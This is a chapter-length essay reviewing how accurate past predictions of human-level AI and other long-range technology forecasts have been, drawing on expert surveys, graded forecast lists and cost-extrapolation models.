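Good, Vinge and Kurzweil argued at length for expecting a runaway or a Singularity. Most people who have predicted when human-level AI will arrive did so in a sentence or two, and many of them were researchers trying to build it. Their predictions go back to the 1950s, so there are enough to search for patterns. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues have also surveyed AI researchers, hundreds and then thousands at a time, asking for probabilities.

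### What the founders said

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines would do better, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon probably meant the prediction literally, and it had not come true by 1980.

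Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, was more careful in 1961, when he was 33: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which means by 1997 if a generation is thirty years.

Minsky may never have made his most famous prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article contained clear mistakes, such as misspelling the name of the robot it was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating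 that range is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were.

I. J. Good publicly revised his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted an intelligence explosion in 1978. Eight years later, in 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which moved his date back by sixteen years.

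After that, predictions that gave a date became rare. The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three from the years 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from computing power, as Vinge and Kurzweil did later.

### Ninety-five predictions reduced to single years

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

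Armstrong and Sotala expected the predicted dates to be poor. People become good judges when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, as chess players do. Someone predicting the first human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight that nobody could schedule.

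Armstrong, who also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each prediction to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "2030 to 2060" became 2045. If a person gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they dated only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline or a range. Vinge's prediction would become 2023 if read as a deadline and 2008 if read as a range.

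The resulting dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%), a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer dates at that distance, which are near enough to make their work important but too far away to be proved wrong for most of a career.

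Researchers who compared expert and non-expert predictions concluded that experts had added nothing. Experts disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. The similarity between the two groups' predictions is weaker evidence against the experts, because nobody could compare the groups' accuracy before the event had happened, and journalists who write about AI get many of their dates from AI researchers.

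Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had about the same time horizons as the full set, and took this as a sign that newer predictions had the same faults as older ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why that doesn't follow. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the start of 2010, twenty of the ten-year predictions, ten of the twenty-year predictions and none of the thirty-year predictions have failed. The failed predictions have a much shorter average horizon than the full set, even though people's habits never changed. If the two groups have similar horizons, then people's habits probably did change.

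### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

Some critics have a simpler explanation for the dates. They think people predict the event within their own lifetimes because they want to see it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk about colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched, but she didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his blog, The Technium.

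Kelly's law says that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His own chart of singularity predictions gives it little support. About half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, and only on the assumption that everyone lives to 100. (Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045.)

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

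The predictors' ages provide another test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned eighty, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, so age and predicted delay would be strongly negatively correlated. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. This is good evidence against the strict law, but it doesn't rule out the weaker one, which is hard to violate because a 40-year-old who predicts anything twenty years ahead satisfies it, even without any wish to escape death.

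AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the pattern might still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save a person from dying, whereas human-level AI wouldn't do so directly. That would reconcile Maes's talk with the later data, but nobody has tested it on a proper sample.

### The people who publish predictions

Before reanalysing the MIRI collection, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, which left 65 in total. The group looked for one-sided records, such as the original collection's inclusion of Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor but not Kapor's. Published predictions can also be one-sided, because people writing books about 2050 will mention AI if they expect it by then but may otherwise write about something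 else.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several effects that can bias published predictions toward earlier dates. For example, people state surprising views more often than ordinary ones, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts estimated the combined effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The median dates in the surveys were later by less than a decade.

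Survey respondents are also a selected group, because people tend to enter fields they are optimistic about. In the cleaned data, the median predicted date was 2033 among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that this kind of selection biases predictions by decades. The estimate is speculative, since the AGI researchers could be more optimistic because they know more.

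The cleaned data also contain a real difference between periods. Predictions from before and after 2000 lie about equally far ahead, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability of six out of six would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{6} \approx 1.6\%$$

So the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic, or at least the six who published dates were.

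### Was the field always too optimistic?

Muehlhauser read histories of AI expecting to learn how much to correct today's predictions for past hype, but came away doubting that the field's history was one inflated promise after another. Many people remember it that way and conclude that today's dates must be inflated too. In his reading, the hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and researchers then learned from their embarrassment. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In 1984, senior AI researchers warned of a coming "AI winter" because they thought expectations were too high.

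Many well-informed people disagreed with Simon and Minsky even in the early years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, one whose individual components had no easily described function, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. At the same panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field's methods in 1965, which Muehlhauser found largely correct.

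In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the typical answer, around 50 years, was further away than in most surveys since 2005. That figure is rough because the questionnaire apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

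Muehlhauser also criticises the widely used data. Of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. People connected to the same circle of futurists also searched for the predictions, so patterns in the sample may reflect that circle more than AI researchers.

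Muehlhauser's argument refutes the claim that AI researchers have been continuously overconfident, but the early predictions were still wrong. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive at the time, so their errors show that technical experts can predict the wrong dates. Muehlhauser admits that he might well have believed them if he had spent less than fifteen hours on the subject and talked mostly to the optimists.

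### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the respondents before collecting their predictions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

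*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) set a harder standard for "high-level machine intelligence", requiring that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers sent their survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with a random half of the authors at the same conferences, and in 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals.

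| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The low response rates would bias the results if people with strong views about AI's future answered more often. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations and paying $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers in industry were under-represented, with a share of respondents about 61% as large as their share of non-respondents, which could matter because companies build the most capable systems.

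Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve F_i(t) through each person's three points, giving that person's probability that the event will have happened by year t. They then averaged the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The dates in the table are the years in which F reaches 50%, which can differ a lot from the typical respondent's own date. If a fifth of the respondents think an event will practically never happen, F reaches 50% only when the other respondents' average probability reaches 62.5%.

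From 2016 to 2022, the predicted date for all tasks barely moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that also gave 2060. The wait therefore shrank as the years passed, unlike in predictions that always put the date twenty years away. Then, in fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved thirteen years earlier. The change of sample doesn't explain this shift, since authors from the original two conferences gave nearly the same answers in 2023 as the other respondents.

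Grace and colleagues also asked about Good's intelligence explosion. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These answers bring an undated idea close to a forecast, although they count the years from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence.

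### Two questions about nearly the same event

The last two columns of the table show that the researchers expected full automation of occupations to come long after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and the dates in the last column should be no later than those in the column before it.

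Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the two groups should then hold about the same beliefs, which makes the gap between their answers more troubling for anyone who wants to use the dates.

The questions differed slightly. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, add that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may imagine employers replacing their staff, even though the question told them to consider only whether machines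 could do the work. All of these explanations are plausible, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but in 2023 the first group predicted a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks within 17 years, and the second group predicted it within 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, which separately give dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

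In a third method, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that pace. The median result was 19 years. The same population, surveyed in the same month, can therefore give estimates of 19, 24 or 93 years depending on the question, so a headline that reports one figure without its question leaves out most of the uncertainty.

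Respondents' answers were also inconsistent with one another. In 2023 they expected machines to do all tasks by 2047, but not to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until 2050. Mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so machines should not be expected to do all tasks before they can solve one.

### How the milestones turned out

The surveys' forecasts for human-level AI can't be checked yet, but the surveys also included dozens of narrower milestones. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table compares some of the dates predicted in 2016 with what happened.

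| Milestone | Even-odds year in the 2016 survey | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Roughly on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Missed |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Slightly early, by 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | About three years early |
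| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |

The surveyed researchers predicted progress in language and games well, but they were too optimistic about robots and far too pessimistic about competition mathematics. Moravec had noted in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like small children, and the researchers seem to have given this too little weight.

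The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best student scored 90.

By 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that a machine would match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition within ten years. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove original, publishable theorems, but to write a bestselling novel about twenty years sooner.

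Between the first survey and the later two, researchers' predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare. In the summer of 2022, respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but ChatGPT was writing them for the public by December 2022.

These errors don't carry over directly to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Human-level AI has to be able to do every task, so its arrival date depends on the last task that machines learn to do. Progress in mathematics can therefore come decades earlier than predicted without bringing that date forward. In 2023, respondents expected it to take 17 years before a robot could install the wiring in a new house, and a high score on the Putnam mathematics competition gives no reason to doubt that forecast.

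### What missed dates imply about present ones

Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has been wrong. This would be true however good the predictors were, because any predicted date that passes before human-level AI arrives is a miss.

A forecast that stays twenty years away isn't necessarily foolish either. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has the same chance λ of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The wait until even odds is then

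$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If the annual chance of human-level AI (λ) is 3.5%, the median wait is about twenty years, and if it hasn't arrived a decade later, the median wait is still about twenty years. AI Impacts makes the same point without the formula. But many years without human-level AI are evidence that the estimate is too high. If the chance had been 3.5% every year since 1960, the probability of reaching 2026 without human-level AI would be only about 10%. Anyone who defends that figure today needs a reason to think the chance has risen. Faster progress since 2022 is such a reason, and Simon had nothing comparable in 1960.

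The record of past predictions justifies wide ranges in forecasts of human-level AI. Experts' answers have differed by decades, both from one another and in response to small changes in a question's wording, and their 2016 forecast for the Putnam math competition was about 25 years too late. The record doesn't support a standard correction, such as adding twenty years to every researcher's prediction, because some recent predictions were too early and others too late.

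Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions hasn't so far settled the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers who predicted AI's progress in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, and that their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Those volunteers were self-selected, whereas a panel of invited experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 for a similar milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well.

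## "The Year 2000" and other long-range technology forecasts

Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has been a miss, but forecasts of technologies such as satellite television, laser weapons and cheap desalination can include hits as well. The best-known collection of such technology forecasts is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by the year 2000.

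### A hundred innovations

Kahn was an American nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. A commission set up to think about the year 2000 asked him to compile likely developments as a starting point for its discussions. He and Wiener published the results in 1967 in a book, *The Year 2000*, and a shorter essay.

Kahn and Wiener's (1967) essay in *Toward the Year 2000* describes a method for projecting society as a whole. They identified thirteen long-term trends, such as urbanisation and the growth of scientific knowledge, assumed they would continue, and extended figures for population and output. They called the result "surprise-free" but warned that a third of a century without surprises would itself be very surprising. The projection did well on population, giving 6.4 billion people in 2000 when the real figure was about 6.2 billion. Simple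 extrapolation would have given 7.2 billion, and von Foerster's equation gave 6.9 billion.

Kahn and Wiener didn't derive the hundred innovations from this method. They thanked four people for suggestions and included the last fifty items partly to show that such a list "can be produced fairly easily".

They were also unclear about how sure they were. In the essay, they wrote that innovation in these areas would "almost certainly occur", but they used "likely" in the list's heading. In the book, they used "very likely", and in its preface they said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

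### How eight judges scored the list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each of the 100 items. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 items met that standard.

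Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers were a clear hit and had one of the four best ratings. Human hibernation for months or years was a clear miss, as was the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Nobody can really judge "new techniques for keeping physically fit", because every decade produces some and Kahn and Wiener didn't specify how new they had to be. The judges disagreed about that item more than almost any other.

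The 45% is not quite the share of innovations that most judges thought had arrived, because an item passes only if its average score is 2 or lower. If seven judges give an item a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails, although seven of the eight thought it had happened. An item that gets four 1s and four 3s averages 2 and passes, although half of the judges thought it hadn't happened.

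Some of the predictions that had failed by 2000 have since come true. Kahn and Wiener expected recoverable boosters for cheap space launches, and SpaceX first landed one in 2015. They also expected computers to serve, to some degree, as "a general intellectual collaborator", which describes today's AI systems much better than anything on sale in 2000.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The economist John Kay wrote in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who extended the pace of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

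### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how many of the innovations Kahn and Wiener expected to arrive. They wrote that responsible people could argue for "a great likelihood" of each one before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or they may have thought that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90%.

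Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the hundred innovations on the main list had a probability above 83%. Someone who gave all of them 83% would have a Brier score of about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

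That argument relies heavily on a loosely worded phrase. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, in which case some items on the main list could have had a probability of 70%. But even 70% is far above 45%, so the forecasts would still be overconfident.

It is harder to say whether they were *skilled*. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same hundred items were, so Muehlhauser has nothing to compare the 45% with.

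### Military forecasts and a generous rule

Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much better record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, with at least four grading each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

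As in Albright's results, forecasts about information did best. The average was 0.87 for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

The rule is generous because it doesn't require anybody to adopt the technology. Kahn and Wiener's list included automated grocery stores, which Kay said in 1998 were technically feasible but not something people wanted. One working store would make that forecast a hit under Kott and Perconti's rule. They had a good reason for the rule, since armies often wait for a war before fielding a new weapon. It suits a manager choosing research projects but is less useful to someone who wants to know what the world will look like.

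Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts, which probably raised the score, and turned "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat "will", which probably lowered it. Their list also includes pairs of forecasts that can't both be true. For example, one source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that there would be none on the ground or in the air. Two such pairs make up four of the nine forecasts in the lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at visible targets, so its average of 0.50 is partly due to disagreement between sources.

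Kott and Perconti also calculated that 89% of the forecasts were right in the sense that they pointed to research areas that had advanced and were still active. By that standard, a 1960 forecast of fusion power by 1990 would count as correct. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

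None of these figures counts technologies that the forecasts missed, which Kott and Perconti regard as a profound limitation. An army may suffer more from a weapon it never imagined than from a predicted one that never appeared. Albright's percentage has the same gap, so it isn't lowered by the absence of satellite navigation from Kahn and Wiener's hundred items.

### Famous futurists

Luu, who gave Kurzweil 7%, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people already known to have good or bad records. Nobody on the list did well. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, while Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt had mostly been too vague to score. Kaku had argued in 1997 that other people's predictions failed because each reflected one person's narrow view, whereas his drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists.

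Luu needed some successes for comparison and added them from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan got his score mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of rash ones. Yegge scored lower, but Luu found his general picture of the future quite accurate, and someone planning a software business in the 2000s would have learned more from it than from Caplan's predictions.

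Luu concludes that the accurate predictors knew a field deeply and learned from their mistakes, whereas the others applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but Luu chose the accurate predictors knowing they had been accurate, and says this could bias the comparison. Such a sample can't show how many people with deep knowledge were wrong, as Simon and Minsky were about AI.

### Forecasts that come true too early

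Some researchers have compared methods instead of people. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy, as part of a project covering about 300 technology forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but experts predicted the largest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Alternatively, the experts may have chosen events that were more likely to happen.

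They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. A ten-year forecast of an event in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

This rule counts a forecast as a miss if it comes true too early. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, the window runs from about 1990 to 2010, so an innovation that arrived in 1985 is a miss. But Kahn and Wiener meant 2000 as a deadline, and wrote that most of their predicted innovations would arrive "long before" then. Albright's judges also treated the year as a deadline.

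In a follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, and analysed 423 of them. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion, and economic forecasts did worst. But forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten, so the steep decline in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found may not apply beyond their sample. The team could establish what had happened for only 57% of the usable forecasts, and those may have been unusually easy, such as population forecasts.

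Both studies found that forecast dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. This does not establish that the forecasts were unbiased, because the error can be measured only for events that have happened. The calculation therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, such as those of human hibernation, which has not happened.

### Can anyone grade the old forecasts?

Mullins carried out the study for Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser wanted to know how much to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that old forecasts can teach us little about this. In a footnote, he advises against drawing major conclusions even from the study he commissioned, partly because it treats every forecast as a claim about timing.

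Some forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast that automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 can't be graded, because a program might do well on IQ tests and be useless for everything else. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to grade. Precise forecasts can't always be graded either, because the data may be missing. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for exactly that year.

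Muehlhauser also complains that few forecasters stated how confident they were. One small set of old forecasts does include probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited questions that Tetlock, a psychologist, had asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

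Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts with a measure called AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that became a nuclear power than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In the published results, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons over 25 years and generalists scored 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

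These impressive scores count against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they point out that Pakistan was obviously a greater risk than Ireland. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time. AUC also measures only how the forecasts are ranked, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but make the calibration quite different.

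### Extrapolating costs

Forecasting a number that people have recorded for decades avoids most of these problems. The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, as a generalised Moore's law predicts, though the percentage differs between technologies. Under Wright's law, a cost instead falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Researchers can test both rules on past data. For example, they forecast a technology's cost in 1990 using only the data available in 1980, then compare the forecast with the recorded cost. They repeat this for other years and technologies. Béla Nagy and colleagues did so for 62 technologies in 2013. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their results, in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind.

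Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be and checked the answer on 53 technologies. A simplified version of their model starts with y, the logarithm of the cost. Each year y changes by a steady amount μ, which is negative if the cost is falling, plus a random shock:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + K n_t$$

Here n_t is random with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and K is the typical size of a shock. Suppose that a forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

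$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that adds to the error every year.

For example, suppose a cost has been falling by about 10% a year for 20 years, with shocks of about 15% (K = 0.15). The central forecast for five years from now is 61% of today's cost, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the actual cost will be between 42% and 88%. For twenty years from now, the central forecast is 14%, and the two-in-three range is 5% to 35%. The twenty-year forecast is still useful, but quoting only the 14% would leave out most of the information in it.

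Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows each shock to be correlated with the previous one. After they rescaled the forecast errors, the errors for many technologies and time horizons followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener could not do.

Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law adds little confidence in a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two rules' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so when one rule is badly wrong, the other usually is too.

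Simple extrapolation can still beat elaborate models. Rupert Way and colleagues, who applied these methods to energy in 2022, looked at nearly 3,000 earlier projections of the cost of solar power in the 2010s. The projections predicted an average fall of 2.6% a year, and none predicted more than 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

But nobody can extrapolate a technology's costs without a history of them, and hibernation never had one. The error bands also assume that future shocks will resemble past ones. Forecasting a cost is also different from forecasting an event, so Kurzweil couldn't date human-level AI from his price curve alone.

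### Why the percentages can't be pooled

| Grader | Sample | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system anywhere, with part marks | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
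| Luu | Futurists on Wikipedia's list with enough clear predictions | Luu's own reading of each prediction | 3–10% |

An average of these results would be meaningless because the scoring rules differ and so does the difficulty of the questions. In the same 1967 volume as Kahn and Wiener's essay, Fred Iklé pointed out that people can make any number of trivial predictions that will come true. The mix of subjects on a list also affects the score. If forecasters get 80% of computing predictions right and 40% of all others, they score 44% on a list with one computing item in ten and 60% on a list that is half computing, with no change in skill.

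A baseline would help, but few studies have one. Kott and Perconti describe an exception, a 1981 set of 18 scenarios for mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13 (72%). Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of skill, though the sample is very small.

The graders also knew how things had turned out. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. A judge who has used the internet will probably overlook the failure of the household prediction, but one who set the criteria in 1967 might have required it to come true. Hindsight can also affect which forecasts are chosen. Kott and Perconti remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of parts of the novel they included, and they might never have come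 across a novel that got everything wrong.

### A fair base rate

When an informed person predicts an ambitious technology within twenty or thirty years and gives no probability, a reasonable rough starting estimate is slightly below 50%. The closest match in the record is Albright's 45%. An unexplained "almost certainly" shouldn't raise that estimate much, given how Kahn and Wiener's list turned out.

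That figure varies widely with the prediction and its author. It could rise to around 80% if the prediction extends an existing trend in computing or communication and needs only a working example to come true. If the prediction must come true within a narrow range of years, or its author is famous for bold predictions about everything, 10 or 15% fits the record better.

Human-level AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It belongs to computing, but the successful computing forecasts of 1967 were mostly for things that engineers already knew roughly how to build, and nobody then knew how to build a machine that could do any intellectual work that a person can. Today's AI systems are improving along trends that researchers can measure, so the 80% figure for computing is more relevant than it was. Some definitions of human-level AI also include physical work, which involves the kind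 of technology that forecasters have predicted less well. A reader could defend a starting probability anywhere from about 30 to 70% for a date twenty years away. Because that range is so wide, direct evidence about AI should soon count for more than the starting figure.

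## Models that compute a date, from biological anchors to AI 2027

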